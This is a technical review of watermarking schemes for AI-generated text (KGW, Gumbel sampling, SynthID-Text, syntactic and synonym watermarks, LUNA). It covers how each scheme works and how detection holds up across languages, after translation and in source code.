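# Watermarking AI text across languages and in source code: what fails and which signals remain

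## How does a text watermark work, and what does it assume?

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model leaves in the text it writes. Human readers don't notice it, but a detector program with the matching secret key can measure the pattern and estimate whether the text came from that model. Universities and online platforms would like such a test, and so would AI developers who want to keep machine-written text out of their training data.

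There are other ways to trace machine text besides watermarking. The owner of a model could store every output and look up suspect texts, but that would mean keeping a record of everyone's conversations. Someone could also train a classifier to tell machine prose from human prose. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) point out that classifiers do badly on unfamiliar material and may flag non-native speakers too often. They propose SynthID-Text, the watermark that Google put into its Gemini chatbot.

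Researchers designed and tested most watermarks for English prose. How well a watermark works in Tamil, in a German translation or in a Python program depends on how a model chooses its words one at a time.

### How a model picks the next token

Language models process and generate text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words, characters or single bytes. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, usually of 50,000 entries or more.

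The model writes one token at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different answers.

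Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p summed over the vocabulary, measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible next tokens. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit. If one of the two has a probability of 99%, the entropy drops to about 0.08 bits, and if one token is certain, it is zero. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples of low entropy. "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", and the first few tokens of a short loop that sums an array determine most of the rest. The watermarks in this section all hide their signal in the draw of the next token, so they can hide almost no signal when only one token is likely.

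### The green-list scheme

The scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which the literature calls KGW, is the one that most later work extends or attacks. In the version with a secret key, the software does the following before each new token:

1. It feeds the key and the last *h* tokens into a hash function, which returns a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
2. It uses that number to shuffle the vocabulary and split it in two. A share γ of the vocabulary becomes the green list, and the rest becomes the red list.
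3. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token and leaves the red ones alone.
4. It converts the logits into probabilities and draws a token as usual.

Adding δ to a token's logit multiplies that token's weight by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ = 2. If a green token and a red token are equally likely, this raises the green token's probability from 50% to 88%. If the green token starts at 1% and the red one at 99%, the green token rises only to about 7%. So the bias mainly changes the output where the model has several likely tokens to choose from. Kirchenbauer and colleagues first describe a harsher version that bans red tokens outright. It is simpler to analyse, but it stops the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack" whenever "Obama" is on the red list.

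To check a text, the detector cuts it into tokens, recomputes the green list at each position from the key and the preceding tokens, and counts how many tokens are green. It never has to run the language model. In unmarked text the expected share of green tokens is γ, the chance rate. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds it:

z = (green − γn) / √(nγ(1−γ))

Here *n* is the number of tokens. In a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, chance alone should produce 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. If the detector counts 90 green tokens, z is about 6.5. If it counts 52, z is about 0.3, which is consistent with chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at z = 4, which a 200-token text reaches with 75 green tokens. Unmarked text of that length should reach it only about 3 times in 100,000.

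Longer marked texts are easier to detect because z grows with the square root of *n*. If a text were 45% green, like the marked text in the example, it would reach a z of only about 3.3 at 50 tokens and go undetected, but at 800 tokens it would reach 13.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a small model, OPT-1.3B, continue news-like web text for about 200 tokens. At the threshold of 4, the detector caught 98.4% of the marked texts with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, and 76.7% with δ = 1. The misses were mostly low-entropy texts. In one, the model had produced a string of dates and times in a fixed format. In another, it had repeated a memorised article almost word for word, and the text's z-score was −1.1, below what chance would give. The detector missed none of the texts in the top three quarters by entropy.

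Kirchenbauer and colleagues also prove how the count depends on entropy. They use a variant, spike entropy, defined as S = Σ p/(1 + cp), where the constant *c* depends on γ and δ. It is small when one token holds nearly all the probability. If S averages at least S\* over a text, the expected number of green tokens is at least

S\* · n · γe^δ / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ)

In the experiment with δ = 2, the average spike entropy was 0.807. At that entropy, the formula guarantees an average of at least 142 green tokens out of 200. The measured average was 159.5, so the bound is conservative.

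If the window *h* is short, someone who collects enough output can work out which tokens the key favours after which words. A longer window makes this harder, but a single changed word then alters the green lists at the next *h* positions, so ordinary editing weakens the watermark more. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a window of two or three tokens for the simple version of the scheme.

### Marking the draw instead of the probabilities

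KGW changes the model's probabilities, and a large δ makes the text worse. Another family of schemes keeps the probabilities and replaces only the randomness used to choose each token. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, described the idea in November 2022 in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. Its names include exponential sampling (EXP) and Gumbel-max.

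A hash of the key and the last few tokens again supplies a seed. The software uses the seed to compute a number *r* between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary, then picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. Say token A has a probability of 0.9 and token B has 0.1. If A gets r = 0.5 and B gets r = 0.8, the values are 0.46 and 0.11, so A wins. B would need a much higher *r* to win, such as 0.95, which would raise its value to 0.60. Over all possible values of *r*, A wins exactly 90% of the time. The user therefore gets each token with the probability the model gave it, although anyone with the key could have predicted each pick.

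The detector recomputes *r* for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − r). Unmarked text averages 1 per token because the numbers are unrelated to the words. Marked text scores higher because the winning tokens tend to have large values of *r*. The size of the increase depends on the distribution of the winning number, which *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (Lattimore, 2026) sets out. A choice between two equally likely tokens raises the average to 1.5, and a choice among four raises it to about 2.1. A forced token leaves it at 1, as in unmarked text.

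The detector therefore needs more text when entropy is lower. For Aaronson's original test, the proven requirement scales with one over the square of the average entropy, so halving the entropy quadruples the text needed. Lattimore's replacement test is close to the best possible for schemes of this kind and needs less text when entropy is low. Lattimore states that watermarking without distortion is impossible at zero entropy.

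The promise of unchanged text holds only for a single draw with fresh random numbers. If the same few words recur, the hash returns the same numbers and the software makes the same pick again. For this reason, *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) classes hashing as a source of distortion and keeps Aaronson's selection rule but drops the hashing.

OpenAI never deployed the scheme. In his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson said the company worried, among other things, that customers would dislike watermarking and leave for a competitor. Google did deploy a closely related scheme.

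### SynthID-Text's tournament

SynthID-Text, the scheme of Dathathri and colleagues, replaces the single draw with a knockout tournament. In a three-round tournament, the software first draws eight candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, possibly with repeats. A hash of the key and the last four tokens gives every token a pseudorandom 0 or 1 for each round. The candidates compete in pairs, where a candidate with a 1 for that round beats one with a 0, and ties are broken at random. Four candidates remain after the first round and two after the second, and the winner of the third becomes the next token.

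The detector averages the zeros and ones of the text's tokens over all rounds. The average should be one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text. But if all eight candidates are the same token, the tournament has no effect.

Dathathri and colleagues use 30 rounds. Running a tournament of that depth would need about a billion candidates, but software can compute the outcome directly. In each round it multiplies a token's probability by 1 + g − μ, where *g* is the token's 0 or 1 and μ is the total probability of all tokens with a 1. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents the scheme in this form. If two tokens are equally likely and only one has a 1, a round raises that token's probability from 50% to 75%. If the only token with a 1 starts at 1%, its probability rises to just under 2%.

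As long as each match has two competitors, the tournament preserves the model's probabilities on average over the random values, as EXP does. Adding competitors strengthens the mark but somewhat reduces quality. Dathathri and colleagues compared marked and unmarked answers across about 20 million live Gemini responses and found that thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, well within noise. They also found that SynthID-Text was easier to detect than Gumbel sampling at equal text length, with an advantage that was small at high entropy and grew as entropy fell.

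### One fixed list

Unigram, from *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023), simplifies KGW by removing the window. The key splits the vocabulary once, and the same green list applies at every position. The bias δ and the z-score are unchanged. Since a token's colour no longer depends on its neighbours, a changed word damages only its own position, and Zhao and colleagues prove that the mark tolerates twice as many edits as KGW with a one-token window.

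A fixed green list is harder to keep secret, because anyone who reads enough marked text can start to guess which words the model overuses. It can also cause false alarms. If a common word happens to be green, every repetition of it counts as new evidence of a watermark, so the guarantee Zhao and colleagues prove against false positives depends on how varied the text is as well as on its length.

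### What the detection figures mean

All these detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for detection. Papers report the results in two ways that can give very different impressions of how well a detector works.

The AUC, which many papers write as AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The TPR at 1% FPR starts from a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts, and gives the share of marked texts that the detector catches at that threshold. (TPR and FPR stand for true and false positive rate.)

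A high AUC can go with a low catch rate because AUC averages over all thresholds, including those too lax to use. Even at 1% FPR, a university that checks 10,000 honest essays accuses 100 innocent students. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow two bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to a catch rate of 50% at 1% FPR, an AUC of 0.90 to 30%, and an AUC of 0.80 to 13%.

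The choice of threshold alone can also change the detection rate. In *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026) tested their own scheme on English texts translated into German. The detector caught 85.7% of them with the threshold set for 5% false positives, and 43.8% of the same texts with it set for 1%.

### Two different multilingual claims

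"It works in other languages" can refer to same-language detection, in which the model writes in German and the detector finds the mark in that text. It can also refer to detection after translation, in which the model writes in English, someone translates the text into German, and the detector still finds the mark. In *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "cross-lingual consistency" for a mark's ability to keep its strength through translation.

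A scheme can detect its watermark very well in the language the text was generated in but fail after the text is translated. Park and colleagues tested same-language detection with their variant of tournament sampling, on text that models wrote in English, Chinese, Korean, Japanese, German and Arabic. They report an average AUC of 0.996 and note that work on translation addresses a different question. Dathathri and colleagues likewise report that SynthID-Text performs consistently across languages, contrasting it with classifiers that fail on languages missing from their training data.

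Schäfer and colleagues found that detection was far worse after translation. They had Llama-3.2-3B write watermarked English texts of 200 tokens and GPT-4o-mini translate them. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, the KGW and SynthID-Text detectors each identified 99.9% of the English originals, but only 2.7% and 2.3%, respectively, of the German translations. These tests used public implementations on a small model, not Gemini, but nothing in the design of SynthID-Text's tournament suggests that a larger model would preserve the signal through translation. Aaronson also concedes that machine translation defeats the Gumbel scheme.

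### Three assumptions

All of these schemes need the model to have more than one plausible next token. How much choice it has depends on the subject, the prompt and the model itself. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can narrow the choice further. A detection rate measured on OPT-1.3B in 2023 may therefore overstate how well the same scheme would work on a stronger model. Source code is especially hard to watermark because the programming language's grammar and the task together fix so many tokens. Some code watermarks mark only the positions above an entropy threshold.

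The detector must also work on the same tokens that the model produced. People share texts as characters, so the detector has to tokenize them again. *ByteMark* (2026) tested the KGW detector on unchanged watermarked texts using a different model's tokenizer. With the right tokenizer, the AUC on web text was at least 0.9998. With a wrong one, it was between 0.42 and 0.58, close to chance, and the detector never caught more than 3.8% of the marked texts. A green list is a list of vocabulary entries, and another tokenizer splits the text in different places and numbers its entries differently, so the recomputed lists are unrelated to the ones the model used. Translation changes the text even more because it replaces the words themselves. Semantic watermarks try to avoid this problem by tying the mark to meaning.

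Finally, the false-positive rate calculated from the z-score relies on the assumption that each token of an unmarked text is an independent draw that comes up green with probability γ. Kirchenbauer and colleagues saw almost no false positives, but they tested only about 500 unmarked texts per setting, far too few to check a rate of 3 in 100,000. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) scored 100,000 Wikipedia passages in many languages, each 256 tokens long, under ten different keys. False positives were much more common than the formula predicts, both for KGW and for Aaronson's scheme.

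Repetition was a main cause, because the hash gives a recurring sequence of tokens the same colour each time, so one lucky match is counted again and again. An ordinary Wikipedia entry on a genus of insects, full of repeated line breaks, had a probability of 10⁻²¹ under the chance hypothesis, so a detector would have called it machine-written with near certainty. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already suggested the remedy, which is to count each combination of window and token only once. Fernandez and colleagues applied that rule, replaced the bell-curve approximation with an exact test, and found that measured and predicted rates agreed, except for a small excess when the green list is fixed, as in Unigram. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) also reports that skipping repeats makes the two rates agree.

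That repair deals with repetition within a text, but it does not guarantee that a threshold set on one kind of text suits another. Schäfer and colleagues set their thresholds on unmarked English text and warn that the 1% false-alarm rate does not carry over to German or French. Their German catch rates were 2.7% for KGW and 43.8% for their own scheme, but nobody has measured the false-alarm rate on German text at those thresholds.

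## Why do watermarks built on English grammar not transfer to other languages?

The token watermarks described so far don't depend on grammar. Older schemes store their signal in sentence structure or in the choice between synonyms. Most of them edit a finished text. For example, a program might rewrite some sentences in a news report so that together they encode a hidden string of zeros and ones, which might identify the owner or the buyer.

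English grammar can be used for watermarking because English often has two ways to say nearly the same thing, such as an active sentence and its passive version, and the choice between them can store one bit. Other languages also have such choices, but they differ from the English ones, so software that finds and makes these choices in English is of little use for other languages.

### Storing a bit in a sentence

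Atallah, Raskin and colleagues (2002), in *Natural Language Watermarking and Tamperproofing*, set out the basic method:

1. A parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, turns each sentence into a tree.
2. The program hashes the tree with a secret key. The first few binary digits of the result are the bits the sentence currently stores.
3. If these are the right bits, the sentence stays as it is. If not, the program rewrites the sentence without changing its meaning, hashes the new tree, and repeats this until the bits come out right.

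For example, the parse tree of "The committee approved the budget on Monday" might hash to 0 when the watermark requires a 1. The program then tries the passive: "The budget was approved by the committee on Monday." If the new tree hashes to 1, the program keeps that version. If not, it can move "on Monday" to the front or write "It was the committee that approved the budget on Monday." The detector reads the bit by parsing the marked sentence and hashing its tree, so it doesn't need the original text. The bit survives if someone later replaces "approved" with "passed", because the tree records only the sentence's grammatical structure.

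The method needs enough rewrites of each sentence to try, and the number available depends on the language's grammar. If a sentence has *t* possible forms and must store *b* bits, the search fails with probability (1 − 2^−b)^t. With three forms, the search fails 12.5% of the time for one bit and 82% of the time for four.

Atallah and colleagues wanted to hide more bits in each sentence than grammar allowed, so they also applied the method to trees of meaning, which list the events in a sentence and who or what takes part in them. The program can then drop information that the text repeats elsewhere, copy it from one sentence into another, or add facts from a database. In their sample news report from 2001, "Afghanistan" could become "the country ruled by Mullah Mohammed Omar". They estimated that each sentence could hold around 8 bits and used 4 in practice.

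They also state that the mark survives translation into any other language because the meaning stays the same. For that to work, an analyser for the second language would have to produce exactly the same tree as the English one, since a single different node changes the whole hash. Their evidence came from a prototype run on a small number of texts, each 12 to 36 sentences long, and they called the data very preliminary. In *Adaptive‐capacity and robust natural language watermarking for agglutinative languages*, Kim and Goebel (2011) describe the scheme as suitable only for English and "merely conceptual".

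### The same sentence in Chinese and Turkish

In Chinese, the example sentence is 委员会星期一批准了预算, word for word "committee Monday approve [completed] budget". The English passive rule moves the object to the front, adds a form of "be", turns the verb into a participle and puts "by" before the committee. Chinese has no participles, and it marks the passive with the word 被 (*bèi*) rather than a verb like "be". The main verb doesn't change, as in 预算星期一被委员会批准了. Traditionally this form suggests that something unwelcome happened, although modern written Chinese also uses it neutrally, so a program that used it as freely as the English passive would produce some odd sentences. Chinese can also use 把 (*bǎ*) to move the object in front of the verb while keeping the sentence active, which has no equivalent in English. A Chinese sentence can therefore store a bit, but the program needs Chinese rules to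 encode it.

Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a segmenter also has to divide the example's eleven characters into words before a parser can build a tree. One segmenter may treat 批准了 ("approved") as one word and another as two. Both choices are defensible, but they produce different trees, and the hashes of those trees agree only half the time.

Turkish puts spaces between words but expresses much of its grammar through word endings. The active sentence is *Komite bütçeyi pazartesi günü onayladı*, and the passive is *Bütçe pazartesi günü komite tarafından onaylandı*. The passive adds an *n* inside the verb and drops the ending *-yi*, which marked the budget as the object. A program that only moves and inserts whole words can't make this change, because it requires rules for taking Turkish words apart and building new ones.

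The same ending, *-yi*, also lets a Turkish writer put the budget first, because it marks the object wherever it stands. *Bütçeyi komite pazartesi günü onayladı* still means that the committee approved the budget on Monday, and only the emphasis shifts. In English, swapping the two nouns gives "The budget approved the committee on Monday," which reverses who approved what.

### Synonyms

The simplest form of synonym substitution needs no parser. The patent *Natural language watermarking* describes early schemes that group words of similar meaning into sets and give each word in a set a binary code. If "approved" stands for 0 and "passed" for 1, the choice between them stores a bit.

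Few synonyms are exact, so replacing words with synonyms makes the text worse. In 2006, Umut Topkara, Mercan Topkara and Mikhail Atallah published a well-known scheme that works this way. *Robust Multi-bit Natural Language Watermarking through Invariant Features* (Yoo, Ahn and colleagues, 2023) reports its scores on four English datasets, using a model to judge whether the edited text still follows from the original. The 2006 scheme scored between 0.84 and 0.89, while the paper's own method scored between 0.96 and 0.98. Kim and Goebel write that substitution also needs a large synonym dictionary and a huge database of which words go together.

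Adapting the watermark to Turkish or Chinese requires more than a new dictionary. Turkish endings change to match the vowels of the word they attach to. *Komite* (committee) and *kurul* (board) are close in meaning, but as objects they become *komiteyi* and *kurulu*, so the program has to remove the old ending and build a new one. Chinese words don't inflect, so they are easier to swap, but the program must first find the word boundaries. It must also distinguish the uses of words such as 通过, which can mean "pass", as with a budget, or "by means of".

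### Newer schemes with English parts

Yoo and colleagues use grammar only to decide where the bits go. Their program finds words that an editor is unlikely to change, such as names and other keywords, or parses the sentence for its dependencies, the links between each word and the word it belongs to. It uses these features to choose the positions of a few replaceable words. At each position, the language model BERT generates words that would fit. The program discards punctuation and word fragments, sorts the best candidates alphabetically and picks the one that encodes the next bits. To read the message, the detector finds the same positions and uses BERT to generate the same candidates.

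The positions are fairly stable under light editing. After a simulated attacker deleted 5% of the words in English film reviews, the program still found the same positions in 94% of cases with keywords and 92% with dependencies. An earlier scheme without such anchors managed 66%. Recovering the message is harder, because the edits also change BERT's suggestions. Even with a version of BERT trained to resist this, 20% of the bits were wrong after the deletions. Yoo and colleagues did not test paraphrasing, which they say may change the syntax substantially.

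Nearly every part of this system is built for English. A small English model from the software library spaCy splits the sentences, recognises names and parses. BERT-base proposes the replacements, and an English model trained to judge entailment ranks which kinds of word are safest to replace. The entailment model makes mistakes even in English, such as giving a score of 0.996 to a change from "underappreciated and misunderstood" to "underappreciated nor misunderstood". In Turkish, the rule against word fragments would probably also make the program discard many of the words that fit best, because tokenizers often cut long inflected words into pieces.

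*PersonaMark* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2024) chooses among candidate sentences instead of editing them. The language model writes several candidates for the next sentence, and a parser labels each word with its grammatical role. For "The committee approved the budget on Monday", spaCy's English labels are, in order, *det, nsubj, ROOT, det, dobj, prep, pobj*. The program joins this string of labels to the user's ID, hashes the result to 0 or 1, and keeps only candidates that hash to 1. About half the sentences in ordinary text should hash to 1, compared with nearly all in marked text. Because each user has a different ID, the detector can also identify which user's account produced the text.

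Replacing words with synonyms leaves most of the labels unchanged, and Zhang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.97 after 40% of the words were replaced. But the test counts sentences, not tokens, so it has little margin in a short text. At their threshold of z = 4, a text of 16 sentences is detected only if every sentence gives a 1. A single 0 lowers z to 3.5, and the detector misses the text.

Zhang and colleagues say the key advantage of dependency grammar is that it applies across languages. Linguists do use it for many languages, and the hash accepts any string of labels. But Zhang and colleagues tested their method only in English, using the English spaCy model and an English readability formula.

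PersonaMark would probably leave most Chinese text unmarked. It marks only sentences of more than five words, and an English tokenizer, which splits text at spaces, would treat a whole Chinese clause as one word or a handful of words. The program would probably work better on Turkish. The English parser would label Turkish words incorrectly, but it would make the same mistakes when the text is written and when it is checked, and the detector needs only consistent labels. It might therefore find the mark in unedited Turkish. Nobody seems to have measured whether the wrong labels would stay the same after small edits.

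Schemes that rewrite sentences can't tolerate parsing errors. If the parser mistakes the subject for the object, the rewritten sentence will be wrong, and readers will notice.

| Where the signal is | What the scheme needs | What differs outside English |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar tree | Parser, rewriting rules, sentence generator | Turkish builds the passive inside the verb; Chinese uses 被 and needs a segmenter first |
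| Meaning tree | Analyser of meaning, fact database, sentence generator | Each language needs its own analyser, and all must produce identical trees |
| Synonyms | Synonym dictionary, inflection rules | Turkish endings depend on the new word; Chinese words have no visible boundaries |
| Words near fixed anchors | Sentence splitter, name recogniser, parser, fill-in model, entailment model | Each tool needs a replacement; inflected words often break into several tokens |
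| Pattern of grammatical labels | Sentence splitter, parser | Parsers use different labels (spaCy's German model calls a subject *sb*, not *nsubj*); the minimum length depends on how words are counted |

### English encoders in schemes that don't use grammar

A watermark can depend on English without containing any grammar rules. Several recent watermarks use an encoder, a model that turns a passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. SIR, for example, uses one to choose its green tokens according to the meaning of the preceding text. He et al. note that SIR's original encoder, C-BERT, handles only English, so they replaced it with a multilingual one before testing SIR on translations. This replacement was easy because multilingual encoders already existed.

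SemField, an October 2026 scheme that selects whole sentences by their meaning, has the same limitation. Gumma, Majumdar and Poria (2026) say in *SEMFIELD* that they built and tested it only for English, and they doubt that its sentence units suit languages without clear sentence boundaries, such as Chinese.

That doubt seems too strong for Chinese, which has no spaces between words but does mark the end of a sentence with a full stop (。). *SAEMARK* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents another scheme that selects text sentence by sentence. Its F1 score, which combines the share of marked texts caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 99.2% on 500 Chinese news items and 99.7% in English. However, Chinese writers often join several clauses with commas, so a passage may contain fewer and longer sentences, which would give SemField fewer choices. The objection applies better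 to Thai, which normally has no punctuation mark for the end of a sentence.

### Do these methods "fail to generalize"?

Yu and colleagues write that syntactic watermarks "fail to generalize across languages", but they give no experiment to support this. None of the nine schemes they compare with their own on Chinese text is syntactic. They cite SemStamp for the claim, but SemStamp is a semantic scheme, since it selects sentences by their embeddings. They are more careful about PersonaMark, saying that its English-specific patterns and unpublished code make it hard to verify whether it works across languages.

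The examples above suggest that a program written for English won't work unchanged in Chinese or Turkish. But grammar-based watermarking isn't limited to English, since researchers had built versions for at least three other languages well before 2025.

In *Watermarking Tools for Turkish Texts* (2006), Meral, Sankur and Özsoy of Boğaziçi University in Istanbul compared changes to word structure, changes to sentence structure, synonym swaps and punctuation changes. *Syntactic tools for text watermarking* (2007), from the same group, argued that Turkish suits syntactic watermarks because it has relatively free word order and many grammatical forms. Kim and Goebel count 21 syntactic tools in the 2007 paper and put the capacity of the group's 2009 version at 0.81 bits per sentence, compared with 0.5 for an English syntactic scheme.

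Kim, Zaiane and Goebel's *Natural Language Watermarking Based on Syntactic Displacement and Morphological Division* uses two operations to watermark Korean text, the first of which splits a word. For example, *chul-pan-doi-go*, roughly "is published, and", contains a noun for publication and a supporting verb. The program separates them and adds a particle that marks the noun as the subject, producing *chul-pan-i doi-go*. If the supporting verb is active, the noun gets an object particle instead. English has no regular operation like this.

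The second operation moves an adverbial, such as a phrase that gives a place or time, within its clause. Kim and colleagues use a Korean question about why there are so many women by themselves in art galleries. It begins with *mi-sul-gwan-e-neun* ("in art galleries"), followed by *woe* ("why"), and its five words have 5, 1, 3, 3 and 3 syllables. The program multiplies these lengths by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and adds the results to get a weight of 91. The key is a prime number. The sentence stores a 1 if the weight, divided by the key, leaves the same remainder as some perfect square, and a 0 otherwise. With 11 as a toy key, 91 leaves a remainder of 3, and so does 25, so the bit is 1. If the program moves "in art galleries" one place to the right, the weight becomes 95, which leaves a remainder of 7. No perfect square leaves 7, so the bit becomes 0.

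Kim and colleagues took this calculation from a Chinese watermark published by Wang and colleagues in 2008. It also worked in Korean because it needs only a list of word lengths, but the grammatical changes did not transfer, so they had to design new ones. They report 0.86 bits per sentence for their scheme, against 0.36 for the Chinese one.

Kim and Goebel later extended the Korean scheme so that a sentence could carry several bits. In a test on 5,000 sentences, they could mark 96% of them and reached an average of 2.84 bits per sentence. To see whether the changes were noticeable, they asked three people to correct the text without telling them about the watermark. For short news sentences, the readers edited 13.6% of the marked versions and 12.5% of the originals. For longer sentences, the rates were 16.9% and 17.9%.

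The capacity figures can't be used to rank the languages because they come from different texts with different sentence lengths. They do show that English has no special advantage, and Korean may well offer more room. Bits per sentence and editing rates are also of little use for judging how these schemes would perform as detectors today, which would require measuring how often they catch marked text at a fixed rate of false alarms. Kim and Goebel recovered every bit from their marked text, but they concede that inserting or deleting sentences defeats the scheme.

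Kim and Goebel suggest that their method could also suit Indo-European languages, where some phrases can also move within limits, but they leave testing this to future work. They say their watermark survives retyping, printing, font changes and reordered sentences, but they don't list translation. An English translation of *chul-pan-i doi-go* has no subject particle, so the detector couldn't read that bit.

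## Do token watermarks work when the model writes in Chinese, Arabic or Tamil?

Token watermarks work well in most of the languages researchers have tested, as long as the text isn't translated. The schemes don't rely on grammar, so nobody has to rewrite them for each language.

Watermarking may reduce text quality more in other languages than in English. A detection threshold that rarely flags human-written English may flag human-written Tamil far more often, because some tokenizers split Tamil letters into fragments and repeat the same few fragments.

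### Detection in six languages

Park and colleagues compared LUNA, their variant of tournament sampling, with eight other schemes in six languages. They used 500 Wikipedia prompts and 500 news prompts per language and scored at most 256 tokens of each answer. The table gives the percentage of marked texts that each of five detectors caught, first for Wikipedia and then for news, at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human-written texts. SWEET is a version of KGW that marks and counts only the positions where the model's entropy is high.

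| Language | Model | KGW | SWEET | SynthID-Text | EXP | LUNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Llama-3.2-1B | 99.8 / 99.2 | 99.8 / 98.2 | 100 / 99.8 | 94.8 / 96.2 | 99.6 / 99.0 |
| Chinese | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 99.8 / 100 | 99.8 / 100 | 99.6 / 100 | 95.8 / 97.2 | 99.2 / 100 |
| Korean | EXAONE-3.5-2.4B | 99.2 / 99.8 | 99.6 / 99.8 | 98.6 / 100 | 99.4 / 100 | 95.8 / 98.0 |
| Japanese | Sarashina2.2-3B | 99.8 / 100 | 99.8 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 99.2 / 100 |
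| German | EuroLLM-1.7B | 99.8 / 97.9 | 99.8 / 97.8 | 98.4 / 95.0 | 97.8 / 94.0 | 98.8 / 95.8 |
| Arabic | Jais-1.3B | 99.8 / 100 | 99.6 / 100 | 99.4 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 99.2 / 99.8 |

Park and colleagues also tested how well the detectors distinguished watermarked text from unmarked text by the same models. Averaged over the twelve combinations of language and source, the AUC was 0.9985 for SWEET, 0.9982 for KGW, 0.9972 for SynthID-Text and 0.9959 for LUNA. EXP had the lowest AUC of the nine schemes, at 0.9876.

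All nine watermarking schemes had a higher AUC for telling watermarked text from human-written text on Chinese, Japanese and Arabic news than on English news, and all nine did worst on German news. But the languages can't be ranked from these figures, because each language had its own model, and some models leave more choice over the next token than others.

The models were also small, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and larger models tend to leave a watermark less choice of next token. A 5% false-alarm rate is lenient too. The results show that token watermarks can work in these six languages, but they don't predict how often a detector would catch text from a leading commercial model.

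### Using grammar to place the mark

LUNA uses grammar, but differently from the older schemes that stored their signal in sentence structure. Its signal is in the choice of tokens, as in SynthID-Text, and grammar only determines how strongly the software marks each one. It works as follows:

1. A tagger, a program that labels words with their parts of speech, processes 20,000 texts in the language. The software counts which tag follows each short sequence of tags.
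2. For each sequence, it calculates λ = H / log₂ K, where H is the entropy of the next tag and K is the number of different tags that followed in those texts. A λ near 0 means that the next tag is almost certain, and a λ of 1 means that all K tags are equally likely.
3. While the model writes, the software tags the text so far and looks up λ. It runs 5 tournament rounds where λ falls in the lowest quarter for that language, 30 rounds in the highest quarter and 15 in between.
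4. The detector tags the finished text, looks up the same values and works out how many rounds each token went through. It then adds up the zeros and ones from those rounds, giving more weight to tokens with a high λ.

In English, a noun nearly always follows an article and an adjective, as in "a quiet ...". Suppose the next tag is a noun 90% of the time, another adjective 8% and something else 2%. Then H is 0.54 bits, and dividing it by log₂ 3 (1.58) gives a λ of 0.34. This is below the lower cut-off for English, about 0.56, so the software runs only 5 rounds. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, λ would be 0.94, above the upper cut-off of about 0.70, and the software would run 30 rounds. Park and colleagues give a Korean example of high λ, the position after an object marker, where a verb, an adverbial or a modifier can follow.

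The next part of speech can be predictable even when the next word is not. After "a quiet", the model could choose "room", "street", "life" or dozens of other nouns, so LUNA marks lightly there even though the model may have plenty of choice. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only syntactic uncertainty, not choices of meaning.

The detector can also tag some words differently from how they were tagged during writing. After "I saw her", a tagger will probably label "her" as an object. If the model then writes "dog", the detector's tagger, which reads the whole sentence, will label "her" as a possessive, and the detector may look up a different λ from the one the model used. The catch rates in the table already include any loss from such mismatches, so the loss can't be large in these six languages.

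LUNA is slightly less detectable than KGW, but it changes the text less. Park and colleagues compared the median perplexity of marked and unmarked answers, where perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. On average, KGW changed the median by 1.29, SynthID-Text by 0.46 and LUNA by 0.045. LUNA also changed four other statistics the least, including measures of repetition and vocabulary variety. All five measures are automatic, and the study had no human readers.

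Some of LUNA's lead comes from tuning it on the evaluation texts. Park and colleagues chose the length of the tag sequences separately for each language and source, picking whichever changed perplexity least on those texts. With one fixed length for all, LUNA's perplexity change rises to between 0.10 and 0.14, still less than a third of the 0.425 for the next-best scheme, MorphMark.

Another problem with the SynthID-Text comparison is that LUNA may owe much of its advantage to running fewer tournament rounds. To make the comparison fair, Park and colleagues gave both schemes the same average number of tournament candidates. The number of candidates doubles with each round, so the deepest tournaments dominate that average. SynthID-Text therefore ran 28 rounds at almost every token, while LUNA averaged about 16. Both schemes preserve the model's probabilities only on average over many keys.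 With a single key, each extra round can push the choice further from what the model would have written.

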